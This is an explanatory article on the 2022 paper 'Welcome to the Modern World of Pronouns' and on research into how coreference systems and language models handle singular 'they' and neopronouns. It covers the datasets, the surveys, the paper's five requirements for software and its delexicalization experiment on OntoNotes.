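# "Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns" (Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy, 2022) and identity-inclusive language technology

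## How language software treated pronouns before 2022

*Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* (2022), by Anne Lauscher, Archie Crowley and Dirk Hovy, is a research paper about how computers handle English third-person pronouns, words such as "he", "she" and "they" that stand in for a person or thing. Its field is natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds software for human language, such as search engines and translation programs. Lauscher and Hovy are computer scientists who were then at Bocconi University in Milan, and Crowley is a linguist who was then at the University of South Carolina. They presented the paper that October at the 29th International Conference on Computational Linguistics.

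Linguists divide words into open classes, such as nouns, which gain new members freely, and closed classes, such as prepositions, which hardly ever do. Grammars have traditionally counted pronouns as closed, and most developers of language software have done the same, working with a short list of forms that are common enough in ordinary text for a program to learn from examples. Lauscher and colleagues claim that English third-person pronouns now function more like an open class, because people coin new ones to express who they are. A coined pronoun that is not widely established is called a neopronoun, and one of the better-known sets is xe, xem, xyr, xyrs, xemself. Software that handles only the old list fails people who use the new forms, and the paper treats that failure as a kind of discrimination.

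### Misgendering and coreference

Misgendering means referring to a person with a pronoun or other gendered word that does not match their gender identity. It can be deliberate or accidental, and Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* that software can cause it too. A web form that offers only "male" and "female" forces non-binary users, whose gender is not simply one of those two, to misgender themselves. A program that infers pronouns from gender can also misgender people, because some non-binary people use "he" or "she", some use several sets of pronouns, and some people who use "they" are not non-binary.

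Much of the research on pronouns in software concerns coreference resolution, the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. One example, adapted from Dev and colleagues, is "Alice Smith plays for the soccer team. They scored more goals than any other player last season." A coreference system has to mark the possible referring expressions, "Alice Smith", "the soccer team" and "they", and then link those that refer to the same person or thing. A reader links "they" to Alice Smith because only a person can outscore any other player. A system trained on text in which "they" is almost always plural is likely to pick the team. If "xe" replaces "they", the system may not recognise it as a pronoun, in which case it never marks the word and cannot link it to Alice Smith.

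Few people use a coreference system directly, but larger programs can contain one. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2021) gives the hypothetical case of a search engine that ranks pages partly by how often they mention the person in the query. It would rank a page about someone who uses "xe" too low because its coreference system would miss many of the mentions.

### How two genders entered the software

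Developers usually train coreference systems on texts in which human annotators have marked the correct links. Cao and Daumé searched thirteen such English datasets for the neopronouns "hir", "xey" and "ey" in all their forms and found none in use (a lone "hir" was almost certainly a typo for "his"). A system trained on these datasets therefore has no evidence that "hir" is a pronoun. In seven datasets whose annotator instructions contain sample sentences with pronouns, "he" appears 37 times, "she" 9 times and "they" 7 times. None of those uses of "they" refers to one specific person. The off-the-shelf tool that Cao and Daumé used to divide text into words also often failed to split "xey're" in two, though it split "they're" correctly.

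Systems also learn statistical associations between pronouns and other words. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote sentences about people identified by occupation, such as a nurse or a carpenter, and tested three systems of different designs on them. The systems resolved "he" and "she" more accurately when the correct answer fitted the job's gender stereotype, by an average of 21.1 points of F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of correct links it finds. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, found that systems were much more likely to link many occupations to one gender's pronouns than to the other's. Their test sentences, known as Winogender schemas, included "they", which the systems could not handle, according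 to Cao and Daumé. But the analysis of bias compared only "he" and "she" with employment statistics, a restriction that *WinoPron* (2024), a revision of the schemas, later criticised.

Many systems also linked names to gender, using a list from 2006 that pairs names with "genders" inferred from the pronouns found near each name in a large body of text. "Bill Clinton", for instance, went with "he" in 97.7% of cases. Cao and Daumé looked up 104 non-binary people from Wikipedia in this list, using the first name alone when the full name was missing or rare. Of the 41 who use "they", the list labelled 39% masculine, 32% feminine and only 5% "plural", the label for "they". It could not correctly label people who use neopronouns, since its only categories were "he", "she", "it" and "they".

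Researchers measure progress with test sets. *Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) introduced the GAP corpus, built at Google in a serious attempt to make testing fairer. In OntoNotes, the most widely used coreference corpus, fewer than a quarter of the gendered pronouns in the test portion were feminine. Webster and colleagues collected Wikipedia passages that contain a pronoun and two names it might refer to. Their raw extraction produced nine masculine examples for every feminine one, so they oversampled feminine pronouns until the two were equal. After quality checks, they discarded masculine examples to restore the balance. The finished corpus has 8,908 pronoun-name pairs, split evenly between forms of "he" and forms of "she".

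GAP also includes a bias measure, the F1 score on feminine pronouns divided by the F1 score on masculine ones. Four existing systems scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the development portion, so all of them did worse on feminine pronouns. The measure was useful because it revealed this gap and gave developers a number to improve. Yet a system could score a perfect 1.0 without being able to interpret singular "they" or any neopronoun. The word "they" occurs in the GAP passages, but systems are not tested on whom it refers to.

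Most work on gender bias at the time also treated gender as binary. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reviews 304 papers published up to mid-2021 and finds that the majority treat gender as a variable with two values. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) had already linked this practice to misgendering and the erasure of non-binary identities. Cao and Daumé randomly sampled 150 NLP papers that mention "gender". Of the 84 in which they could judge the point, 78 assumed that social gender is binary, including, as they acknowledge, two of Daumé's own. Only 2 of 56 allowed for neopronouns or for "they" as the pronoun of a specific person.

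### What the failures looked like when measured

Cao and Daumé tested how much people and coreference systems rely on guesses about gender when deciding whom a pronoun refers to. They took Wikipedia passages with one pronoun and two candidate names, and hid the gender cues one kind at a time. They replaced "she" with "they", "xey" or "ze", full names with an initial and a random surname, and words like "sister" with words like "sibling", and they removed titles such as "Mrs." Paid online workers then chose which name the pronoun referred to. The workers' accuracy fell significantly when the pronoun no longer showed gender, and five coreference systems showed much the same pattern with lower accuracy overall. So the human judgments that systems learn from already include some of this guessing. Cao and Daumé acknowledge that the effect is probably smaller in ordinary writing, because an author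 who knew the pronoun was ambiguous would often repeat the name.

Cao and Daumé built a second dataset, GICoref, to test systems on real text. It contains 95 documents: Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction. The pronouns were 27% "he", 20% "she", 35% "they" and 18% neopronouns, according to an earlier version of the study (Cao and Daumé, 2019). The best of the five systems reached an F1 of 34%. One of the five had scored about 60% on the field's standard test, but the scores are only loosely comparable because fan fiction differs from standard test material in more than its pronouns.

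Cao and Daumé made a cleaner comparison within the same documents by counting how many pronouns each system detected, whether or not it linked them to the right person. Every system found at least 95% of the forms of "he" and "she". The average was around 90% for "they" and about 13% for neopronouns, and two systems found no neopronouns. Some systems also linked pronouns to the wrong person. Given a passage in which Tom and Mary are at home and "Tom regards herself in the mirror", two systems linked "herself" to Mary, although the grammar of the sentence means it refers to Tom.

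Standard scores can hide such errors, even when a translation program misgenders every woman in a text. Cao and Daumé changed every "she" to "he" in the reference translations from several years of machine translation contests. BLEU, the usual automatic score for translations, fell by an average of only 0.67%.

Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people who knew something about AI, let them try demonstrations of three language tasks, and asked what harm, if any, each task could do. For every task, more than 84% could think of a bad outcome for non-binary people, and they rated the harms of machine translation as the most severe. One worry about coreference was that a ranking system might undercount a researcher's citations because the researcher uses "xe". Another was that software for signing leases might fill in "he" or "she" for a tenant who uses "they". The sample was small, all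 but two respondents were white, and Dev and colleagues presented the survey mainly as a trial of its design. It is therefore better evidence of which harms are possible than of how often they occur.

The second half of their study looked inside the models. English Wikipedia, a common source of training text, had over 15 million instances of "he" in March 2021 and a few thousand each of "xe" and "ze". Most instances of "xe" and "ze" were not pronouns, since "xe" was usually the name of an organisation and "ze" a Polish word.

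Methods like GloVe turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers, based on the words that occur around it. Words used in similar ways end up close together. In GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "he" included "his", "man" and "himself". Those of "xe" were fragments such as "xa" and "gtx", and those of "ze" were mostly foreign words, so neither vector could help a program treat the word as a pronoun.

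BERT, a language model that takes a word's context into account, did little better. Dev and colleagues gave it pairs of sentences. The first used a possessive pronoun for a named person, as in "Alex went to the hospital for xir appointment", and the second began with a blank for the matching subject pronoun. They varied the wording and used 919 names that are not strongly associated with men or women.

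| Pronoun | Occurrences in English Wikipedia | Blanks that BERT filled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| he | over 15 million | 86.1% |
| she | 4.8 million | 78.5% |
| they | 4.9 million | 52.1% |
| xe | 4,500 | 0% |
| ze | 7,400 | 0% |

The zeros arise because BERT's built-in vocabulary does not contain "xe" or "ze" as whole words. Grammar may account for part of the shortfall for "they", because the word after the blank in the template, as Dev and colleagues print it, is "was", which does not agree with "they". A separate experiment without this problem also suggests that BERT handles singular "they" less well than "he". Dev and colleagues trained one version of BERT to tell plural "they" from "he", and another to tell plural "they" from singular "they", with the pronoun itself hidden. On new sentences with plural "they", the first was right 83.3% of the time and the second 67.7%.

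Lauscher and colleagues summarise these results by saying that singular "they", "xe" and "ze" have no meaningful vectors in GloVe and BERT. That is fair for "xe" and "ze" but oversimplifies the finding for "they", whose neighbours in GloVe include "their" and "them", as suits a pronoun. However, GloVe gives each spelling a single vector, and most uses of "they" in Wikipedia are plural, so the singular use has no representation of its own. In BERT, the singular and plural uses are hard to tell apart.

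### From gender to identity

By 2021, researchers had shown that existing systems failed on neopronouns and had largely explained why. Dev and colleagues had also written that English pronouns are always evolving and warned against lumping all non-binary people into a third category. Lauscher and colleagues name Cao and Daumé's study as the closest to their own and add two things to it.

Pronouns can express parts of identity other than gender. In Arabana-Wangkangurru, an Australian language, the choice of pronoun depends on whether the person belongs to the same social or ritual group. For English, Lauscher and colleagues give the example of otherkin, people who do not identify as entirely human and who often use pronouns made from a matching noun, such as "vampself". They describe their paper as the first in NLP to acknowledge otherkin identities, though the linguist Ehm Hjorth Miltersen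 had written about such pronouns in 2016.

The other addition, the open class, has the larger technical consequence. If people can make a pronoun out of almost any noun, developers can't solve the problem by adding missing neopronouns to a list and collecting more examples, because no list will ever be complete. A system has to handle forms it has never seen. The strength of this claim depends on how many people use such forms and for how long. Lauscher and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows which forms will last, but argue that software should adapt anyway because people are using them now.

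The paper exists in two versions. Lauscher and colleagues released the first in February 2022 and called it an "initial and living draft". It already has the catalogue of pronouns, the five requirements for software and the coreference experiment, but they based the requirements on their own expertise and on informal conversations with people who use gender-neutral pronouns. They acknowledged this limitation and promised a structured survey, which they added to the October conference version, with mostly non-binary participants. The experiment's results are the same in both versions. The requirements are also the same, except that the fifth now refers to individuals defining their own pronouns, so the survey participants were judging a list that the researchers had already drawn up.

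## The kinds of pronoun in use and the five requirements for software

Lauscher and colleagues based their requirements on a catalogue of the third-person pronouns that English speakers now use. Academic work covered only some of these pronouns, so they also searched wikis and social media. The table gives at least one full pronoun set for each main type.

| Type | Subject ("__ left") | Object ("I saw __") | Possessive ("__ coat") | Possessive alone ("it is __") | Reflexive |
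|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered | he | him | his | his | himself |
| Gendered | she | her | her | hers | herself |
| Gender-neutral | they | them | their | theirs | themself |
| Neopronoun | xe | xem | xyr | xyrs | xemself |
| Neopronoun | thon | thon | thons | thons | thonself |
| Nounself | vam | vamp | vamps | vamps | vampself |
| Emojiself | (emoji) | (emoji) | (emoji)s | (emoji)s | (emoji)self |
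| Numberself | 0 | 0 | 0s | 0s | 0self |
| Nameself | John | John | Johns | Johns | Johnself |

Speakers have used singular "they" for an unknown person since the late 1300s, though its use for a specific non-binary person is recent. "Thon" dates from 1858. The last four types, which Lauscher and colleagues treat as kinds of neopronoun, are newer, and each is based on a noun, an emoji, a number or the person's own name.

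The evidence for these four types is uneven. Lauscher and colleagues found no academic description of emojiself pronouns, which people use only in writing, but found examples on Tumblr, Twitter and Reddit. For numberself pronouns, they cite a single Tumblr post. Its web address contains the words "I think numbers as pronouns would be pretty cool", so the post may be a suggestion rather than a report of actual use.

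Nounself pronouns are much better documented. In *Nounself pronouns*, Miltersen (2016) traced them to the blogging site Tumblr, where the first known example appeared in late 2013. Non-binary people who wanted alternatives to the existing neutral pronouns apparently invented them, and the link with otherkin came later. In spring 2015 Miltersen circulated a questionnaire on Tumblr and analysed 134 responses from people who used pronouns other than "he", "she", "they" and "it". The respondents' median age was 18, and 83 of them identified as otherkin, a few tentatively.

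They reported 78 pronoun sets, 34 of which occurred only once. Users had compiled lists of as many as 400 sets. The same noun can produce more than one set. For example, "bird" gives both bird/bird/birds/birdself and bi/bir/birs/birself. This freedom to coin new forms is the main support for the claim that pronouns now behave like an open class.

Miltersen also asked why people had chosen their pronouns. Sixty respondents mentioned a part of their identity other than gender, such as their personality or an interest, and only 22 mentioned gender. But when a separate question listed gender as an option, 120 said their pronouns reflected it. Many respondents may not clearly separate gender from other parts of their identity.

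### Several sets, or none

A person can have any number of pronoun sets, including zero. Some people with several sets accept any of them at any time, even two in one sentence. Others alternate between sets. A performer may use one set on stage and another at home, and a genderfluid person's pronouns may change with their sense of gender. People who use mirrored pronouns want each speaker to refer to them with the speaker's own pronouns. Auxiliary pronouns are a fallback for speakers who can't manage the preferred set, for example when they have to say an emojiself pronoun aloud. In Miltersen's questionnaire, 127 of the 134 respondents had auxiliary pronouns. People who use no pronouns usually ask others to repeat their name.

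These preferences are hard to record in a single database field. The Gender Census (2025) is an annual volunteer-run online survey of people who do not fit neatly into "man" or "woman". The 2024 survey included a question about how others should choose among a person's pronouns, but the organiser left it out of the report because the answers were too individual to summarise.

The catalogue omits the use of "it" for a person. Lauscher and colleagues say that their list is incomplete, but this omission matters because "it" is now more popular among Census participants than any neopronoun. "It" also poses a different problem for software, because a system already has the word in its vocabulary but has learned that it refers to things.

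### What the Reddit search shows

To find out whether people use neopronouns in ordinary conversation, Lauscher and colleagues searched 127,445,911 lines of Reddit threads from 2010 to 2021. Because anyone may coin a new form, they could not work from a list and instead looked for words ending in "self" or "selves". They then removed familiar words such as "yourself" and "ourselves", common variants such as "urself", and expressions such as "do-it-yourself".

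That left 9,075 distinct words, mentioned 74,768 times. "Themself", which is not a neopronoun, accounted for 24,697 of the mentions, or about a third. "Xemself" appeared 24 times, roughly once every five million lines. Most of the words, such as "peachself", appeared only once.

The 9,075 words include false positives that Lauscher and colleagues left in, such as "non-self", a term from Buddhist philosophy, and "tomyself", a typing error. Only one of the six excerpts they print sincerely uses a neopronoun for a real person. Its writer asks how to support a partner who uses "ze". In another, a player complaining about a video game writes "I still want meowself to play it", where "meowself" is a cat pun on "myself". A third writer calls such pronouns "utter bullshit", and the other three excerpts are jokes or mockery.

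The search also misses some people who use neopronouns, because reflexives are much rarer than subject forms and someone can write "xe" many times without needing "xemself". Lauscher and colleagues say that they only wanted to show that neopronouns occur in real conversations. The search does this, but it cannot show how many people use them.

### How common neopronouns are

Surveys give a better idea, although none samples the general population. The 2025 Gender Census had 43,096 usable responses. Participants could choose several pronouns, and 75.0% chose "they", 40.6% "he", 34.1% "she" and 22.8% "it". Of all respondents, 14.4% preferred to avoid pronouns or to use their name, and 32.9% chose or typed in at least one neopronoun, most often "xe" (8.8%) and "fae" (6.2%).

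That last figure probably overstates everyday use. Participants said which pronouns they would be happy with if everyone accepted all pronouns and found them easy to learn. The survey also spread through social media and word of mouth, and three-quarters of participants were 30 or younger. The answer format affects the results too. When the organiser added the nounself set "star" to the tick-box options, ten times as many people chose it as had entered it by hand the year before.

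The figure is lower when people are asked about current use. *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect in TGNB Young People* (2025), from the Trevor Project, which runs crisis services for young LGBTQ+ people in the United States, covers 12,174 transgender and non-binary people aged 13 to 24. Ten percent said they used a pronoun other than "he", "she" or "they". "It" was among the most common of these, so the share using neopronouns must be below ten percent, within a group that is itself a small minority.

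In the Census, "xe" stood at 9.7% in 2016 and has stayed between 7% and 11% since, while "it" rose from 5.6% in 2020 to 22.8% in 2025. Participants also typed in 2,259 pronoun sets that were not on the list, but only 499 of those came from more than one person. English pronouns therefore seem open in the sense that people freely add to them, though few of the additions spread. For software, it matters more that people add pronouns than that few spread, because a program may encounter a form that only one person uses.

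### The five requirements

Lauscher and colleagues call their requirements "desiderata" and number them D1 to D5. The wording below is theirs; the examples are new.

- D1: "Refrain from assuming an individual's identity and pronouns." Given "John told the nurse that she could go home", a system should not rule out John as the person going home just because most people called John use "he".
- D2: "Allow for the existing sets of pronouns as well as for neopronouns." In "Alex forgot xyr keys, so xe went back", a system should recognise both "xyr" and "xe" as pronouns and link them to Alex.
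- D3: "Allow for novel pronouns at any point in time." Suppose Kai has just adopted pronouns based on "fern". In "Kai was late because fern missed the bus", a system that takes "fern" for a plant, or for a second person called Fern, gets it wrong.
- D4: "Allow for multiple, alternating, and changing pronouns." If Jo uses both "she" and "he", then "Jo said she would drive, but he forgot the keys" may be about one person. A system that always assumes two people will misread it.
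- D5: "Provide an option for individuals to define their sets of pronouns." A user tells a chatbot that she has a colleague, Sam, who uses "ze" and "zir". "Sam finished zir report" is then right, and "Sam finished her report" is wrong.

Better training data might be enough for D2 but not for D3, which follows from the claim that pronouns are an open class. D5 applies less widely, as Lauscher and colleagues acknowledge, because many models never interact with the people described in the text they process. The four modeling methods compared in the paper differ in how many of the requirements they meet.

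### How far the survey supports them

Lauscher and colleagues surveyed people whom the requirements affect. A pre-study with 149 participants ran from March to May 2022, and 44 people took part in the main phase that summer. After removing participants under 18, the researchers analysed 39 responses, most of them from people who identify as non-binary. Participants rated each requirement from 1 ("I don't agree") to 5 ("I absolutely agree"), and the order of the requirements varied between versions of the survey. A separate part asked about machine translation.

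| Requirement | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 or 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: do not assume | 3 people | 0 | 36 | 4.38 |
| D2: existing sets and neopronouns | 1 | 2 | 36 | 4.62 |
| D3: novel pronouns | 1 | 5 | 33 | 4.38 |
| D4: multiple and changing sets | 3 | 1 | 35 | 4.46 |
| D5: let people define their own | 1 | 2 | 36 | 4.62 |

Agreement was high throughout, and the pre-study showed the same trends. The differences between requirements reflect the answers of only a few people. For example, three participants (8%) disagreed with D1, and three disagreed with D4. D3, the most distinctive requirement, received the most neutral answers.

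The survey's respondents were recruited through LGBTQIA+ networks, including Queer in AI and a committee on LGBTQ+ issues in linguistics. This makes sense if the aim is to hear from people whom software misgenders. But members of such groups have often already thought about language and technology, and they may be more favourable to the requirements than other non-binary people, let alone the wider public. The survey supports the claim that the requirements suit many of those affected, though it provides little evidence of how much anyone else would accept to meet them.

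The bigger weakness is that participants rated each requirement on its own, without being shown its drawbacks. In practice, the requirements can conflict with accuracy and privacy. A system that follows D4 can no longer rely on a change of pronoun to tell two people apart, so it may make more mistakes about everyone. Asking people for their pronouns, as D5 suggests, avoids guessing, but some people would rather not disclose them to a company or an employer. High scores on five separate scales don't show which requirement participants would give up first, or how many extra errors they would accept to keep one.

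### The argument for changing software

The paper moves quickly from its catalogue of pronouns to its requirements for software, but the argument can be set out in steps. People use pronouns outside the old list to express who they are, and referring to them with the wrong pronoun harms them. Software built around the old list either uses wrong pronouns or overlooks these people, and so discriminates against them. Lauscher and colleagues add that such discrimination is at odds with the United Nations' goal of gender equality, and conclude that developers should adapt. This conclusion also requires the premise that adapting wouldn't make the software much worse for everybody, since the duty to adapt would be weaker if it did. The paper's coreference experiment measures one such loss in quality.

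The philosophers Dembroff and Wodak (2018) give the fullest defence of the step about harm in *He/She/They/Ze*. They start with a case that many readers already accept was wrong, in which a politician publicly called a transgender woman "he". They argue that it was wrong for four reasons. It expressed disrespect for her and for others like her, it implied that people may shut her out of things meant for women, it made her behaviour harder for others to understand on her own terms, and it reinforced the ideas behind all of these problems. They then argue that enough of this also applies to calling someone "he" or "she" who is neither a man nor a woman.

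There is some empirical support too. In the Trevor Project data, 11% of young people whose pronouns were respected by most or many of those around them had attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 17% of the rest. After adjustment for age, sexual orientation, gender identity and race or ethnicity, the first group's odds were 31% lower. This is a correlation, and families who respect a child's pronouns probably support the child in other ways. The data also concern how people behave, and a program's mistakes may hurt less or differently.

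Dembroff and Wodak defend a duty to avoid wrong pronouns, which is weaker than a duty to use the right ones because a speaker can simply use the person's name. Their argument therefore supports D1 more directly than D2 or D3. It is also about gender, so it doesn't show that ignoring a pronoun that expresses a love of bats or a kinship with vampires is equally harmful. There is much less evidence for extending the case from gender to identity in general, as "Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns" does.

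### Objections and replies

Some critics accept only part of the list. The biologist Jerry Coyne, writing in *CNN's guide to neopronouns* (2023) on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, does not object to "they" or to "he" and "she" for transgender people, but compares the long lists of other forms to "going down the rabbit hole". This objection is stronger for rare forms, because work on a form with one user helps only one person. However, developers do not have to add forms one at a time to meet the requirements. A general method for unfamiliar pronouns would cover the rare ones together, and would not take more work as the list grew.

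Miltersen also found critics on Tumblr, Reddit and elsewhere who argued that nounself pronouns are hard to remember and put disabled people and second-language speakers at a disadvantage. People who use nounself pronouns reply that they offer auxiliary pronouns for this reason, and Miltersen notes that there is little evidence for or against this disadvantage. The same critics worried that unusual pronouns make it harder for transgender people to be taken seriously. One respondent answered that people had refused "they" and "xe" as well.

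Dembroff and Wodak go further on the difficulty of learning new pronouns, although they support non-binary people. They argue that English pronouns are a closed class, so learning even one new pronoun is very hard and learning dozens is infeasible, and that well-meaning speakers would constantly mix up who uses which. Their argument directly contradicts the claim that pronouns are an open class, at least as a claim about what speakers can learn.

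A closed class of pronouns can evidently take in a new member, as Swedish did with "hen". According to Renström (2025), in *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, a heated public debate in 2012 made the word known to all Swedish speakers, and attitudes to it, at first quite negative, softened over the following years. But this is only a partial test, because "hen" is a single word that had national publicity. By contrast, only about a quarter of American English speakers in a 2022 study knew that "ze" was a non-binary pronoun. Japanese, sometimes cited as a language with an open class of pronouns, is a weak comparison because its pronouns lack the grammatical features that distinguish English pronouns from nouns, as *Pronouns beyond phi-features* explains.

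The limits of human memory matter less for software, because a program can store thousands of pronoun sets and its developers have to solve the problem only once. Software can still assign someone the wrong pronouns, which is a reason to let people state their own.

The most far-reaching alternative is to use "they" for everyone. Saguy and Williams (2019) proposed this in *Why We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns*, arguing that gendered pronouns draw attention to gender where it is irrelevant and so invite bias. Hanna, Stevens and colleagues (2019) replied in *Actually, We Should Not All Use They/Them Pronouns* that many transgender people have fought for recognition as women or men, and that a universal "they" would take that recognition away. They added that Bengali has no gendered pronouns, yet its speakers are just as keen to sort people by gender.

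Saguy and Williams then wrote *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually* with Dembroff and Wodak. The four defend "they" as a default and a long-term goal, but do not want anyone to override a person's request for specific pronouns, so their position is compatible with D5.

A program that uses "they" by default could avoid guessing a stranger's pronouns when it generates text. This default does not help search engines and coreference systems process texts in which people will go on writing "xe" and "fae". It also works only if it applies to everyone. Saguy and colleagues describe an airport security officer who thanked each passenger with "sir" or "ma'am" but said only "thank you" to one gender-nonconforming traveller, who found this stigmatising. Software would do much the same if it wrote "he" and "she" for most people and used "they" only for those whose pronouns it could not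 handle.

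## Four ways to model pronouns and what removing them costs

Lauscher and colleagues compare four approaches to modeling pronouns and judge each against D1 to D5. The approaches differ in how they handle a sentence such as "Robin lost xyr ticket, so xe bought another," in which a coreference system should link both "xyr" and "xe" to Robin.

In the classic approach, a model learns each pronoun from examples of its written form. The method allows new pronouns unless a developer fixes the vocabulary by hand, but the model learns well only the forms that are common in its training text. It would probably link "his" or "her" to Robin, but it may leave "xyr" and "xe" unlinked, or take "xe" for the name of a second person. It also learns any association in its training text between the name Robin and a gender.

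Bucketing, which Dev and colleagues had already discussed, sorts pronouns into a fixed number of classes, such as "male", "female" and "other". Both "xyr" and "xe" go into "other", as would any newly invented form, so the model can link both words to Robin. But bucketing still sorts people by gender, and "other" remains a small class with few training examples. The model also treats "xe" and "ze" as the same, so it can't use them to tell two people apart. It is uncertain whether bucketing meets D4, because someone who alternates between "xe" and "ze" stays in one class, while someone who alternates between "she" and "xe" moves between two.

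Delexicalization replaces every pronoun with a neutral placeholder. The model's input becomes "Robin lost PRP$ ticket, so PRP bought another", where PRP and PRP$ are standard grammatical tags for personal and possessive pronouns. The sentence is the same whether Robin uses "he" or "she", so the model has to link the placeholders to Robin from context and cannot learn to associate a name with "he". Researchers had already used the technique in tasks such as fact verification, where the wording of the examples can mislead a model. Delexicalization does not meet D5, because a model that never receives written pronouns cannot use the ones a person has chosen.

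The fourth approach adds pronoun information afterwards. It follows the advice in several LGBTQIA+ guides to start with a generic pronoun such as "they" and switch once the other person has named their own. A program would first write "Robin lost their ticket, so they bought another", then change "their" to "xyr" and "they" to "xe" when a user supplied Robin's pronouns. Lauscher and colleagues suggest doing this through extra training on synthetic sentences or through simple substitution while the program runs, but they tested neither. Telling a chatbot someone's pronouns is a basic version of this, though *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) reports that language models' accuracy on neopronouns is still inconsistent.

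| Approach | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic statistical modeling | no | no | no | no | no |
| Bucketing | no | yes | yes | uncertain | no |
| Delexicalization | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Adding information afterwards | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These are judgments about what each approach makes possible. Delexicalization is the only approach that Lauscher and colleagues changed a system to try, and they measured the resulting loss in performance.

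### The coreference experiment

Delexicalization hides pronouns from a system, which could make it do badly at tasks that depend on them. To measure the effect, Lauscher and colleagues replaced 98,677 pronouns in the English part of OntoNotes 5.0, which includes news, telephone conversations, weblogs and talk shows. They replaced 80,424 with PRP and 18,253 with PRP$.

They used a model that Dobrovolskii (2021) introduced in *Word-Level Coreference Resolution*. It first runs the text through RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, to get a vector for each word in its context. It then scores possible links between words with a quick calculation and keeps the best few candidates for each word. It scores those candidates again with a more careful calculation, adds the two scores, and picks the candidate with the highest total. If every total is negative, it leaves the word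 unlinked. Finally, it expands the linked words into full phrases, so that "player" becomes "the best player".

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a model's links that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct links that it finds). If a text contains sixteen correct links and a model produces ten, eight of them correct, its precision is 80%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is about 62. Coreference researchers usually report the average of three versions of F1. One counts links, another checks how well each mention's group matches the correct group, and the third compares whole groups with each other.

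| Where pronouns were replaced | Precision | Recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 79.2 | 82.1 | 80.6 |
| Test texts only | 61.0 | 58.6 | 59.4 |
| All texts, including training | 75.7 | 77.1 | 76.4 |

Lauscher and colleagues take the 21-point drop in the second row as a sign that the model relies heavily on the written forms of pronouns. They call the third row "highly encouraging", because a model trained on placeholders loses only 4.2 points.

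A loss of 4.2 points is substantial by the standards of the field. D'Oosterlinck, Bitew and colleagues (2023) report in *CAW-coref* that the best system at the time, built on a language model with 13 billion parameters, scored only 2.6 points higher than their own run of the word-level model.

However, the experiment probably overstates how much removing pronouns hurts performance, as Lauscher and colleagues point out. They replaced every personal pronoun, including "I" and "you", so "I told you she would call me" became "PRP told PRP PRP would call PRP". "I" and "you" don't show gender, so they don't need to be hidden, and hiding them makes a conversation much harder to follow. In the Dutch texts that van Boven, Du and Nguyen (2024) used for *Transforming Dutch*, only 59.2% of personal and possessive pronouns were third-person singular. The placeholders were also new to RoBERTa, and more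 training with them might have reduced the drop in performance further.

The placeholders' novelty also makes the 21-point drop hard to interpret. When PRP first appears in the test, the model loses the familiar pronoun, and the strange symbol may also disrupt how it processes nearby words. Lauscher and colleagues ran no comparison that separates the two effects. When van Boven and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" with gender-neutral pronouns in Dutch texts, the same type of model's overall score fell by only 2 to 3 points. They changed fewer words and used a different measure, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the smaller drop suggests that much of the 21-point drop may come from the placeholders themselves.

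### From equal treatment to fairness

Lauscher and colleagues infer that a delexicalized model represents neopronouns in the same way as established pronouns, and that the approach can therefore increase fairness. The representations are the same by design, because "xe" and "he" become the same symbol. But the experiment doesn't show that the system works well for people who use "xe", because OntoNotes has practically no neopronouns and the experiment did not score any separately. It measured how much delexicalization lowers performance on texts about other people, without measuring any benefit to people who use neopronouns.

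A later test shows how much they could gain. *WinoPron* includes results for CAW-coref, which has the same design as the 2022 model apart from a change in how it handles phrases such as "Tom and Mary". On sentences about two people, such as a counselor and a patient, CAW-coref had an F1 of 79.6 for "he" and 38.6 for "xe". When it linked "xe" to someone, it was right 88.1% of the time, but it found only 24.7% of the correct links. Even when the sentence mentioned just one person, it found only 15.8%. Its main problem was therefore leaving "xe" unlinked, which delexicalization might well fix. If its score for "xe" came anywhere near its score for "he", the benefit to people who use "xe" would be far larger than 4 points. Other systems have less to gain. SpanBERT-large, for example, scored 71.5 for "he" and 68.5 for "xe".

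A program can replace "xe" with PRP only if "xe" has been tagged as a pronoun. OntoNotes comes with grammatical tags, but in ordinary text a program called a tagger has to add them. If the tagger labels "xe" as a noun, "he" becomes PRP while "xe" stays as it is, and the unequal treatment returns. Taggers can learn a particular new pronoun quite easily. According to van Boven and colleagues, *Computer, enhence* (Björklund and Devinney, 2023) closed the gap between the Swedish pronoun "hen" and gendered pronouns by including "hen" in just 2% of training sentences. D3 requires more, because a tagger would have to recognise a form such as "fern" the first time it appears.

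Another result in *WinoPron* hints at how much it matters that a model recognizes a word as a pronoun. FLAN-T5-xl, a general language model, scored 88.8 for "he" and 88.0 for "xe" on the two-person sentences. Its instructions asked who "xe" referred to, which identified the word as a pronoun. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same model scored 88.2 for "he" and 69.4 for "xe" on the simpler one-person sentences, where some of the instructions were confusing.

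Delexicalization also discards useful information. In "Robin put on xyr coat while Maria looked for her keys. Then xe left", "xe" clearly refers to Robin. After replacement, the text reads "Robin put on PRP$ coat while Maria looked for PRP$ keys. Then PRP left", and "PRP" could refer to either person. The original inference is compatible with D1, which rules out guessing from names, because the text itself shows which pronoun Robin uses. Delexicalization removes this evidence along with the stereotypes. The loss could be greatest for people with unusual pronouns, since a rare form is an especially clear sign of who is meant.

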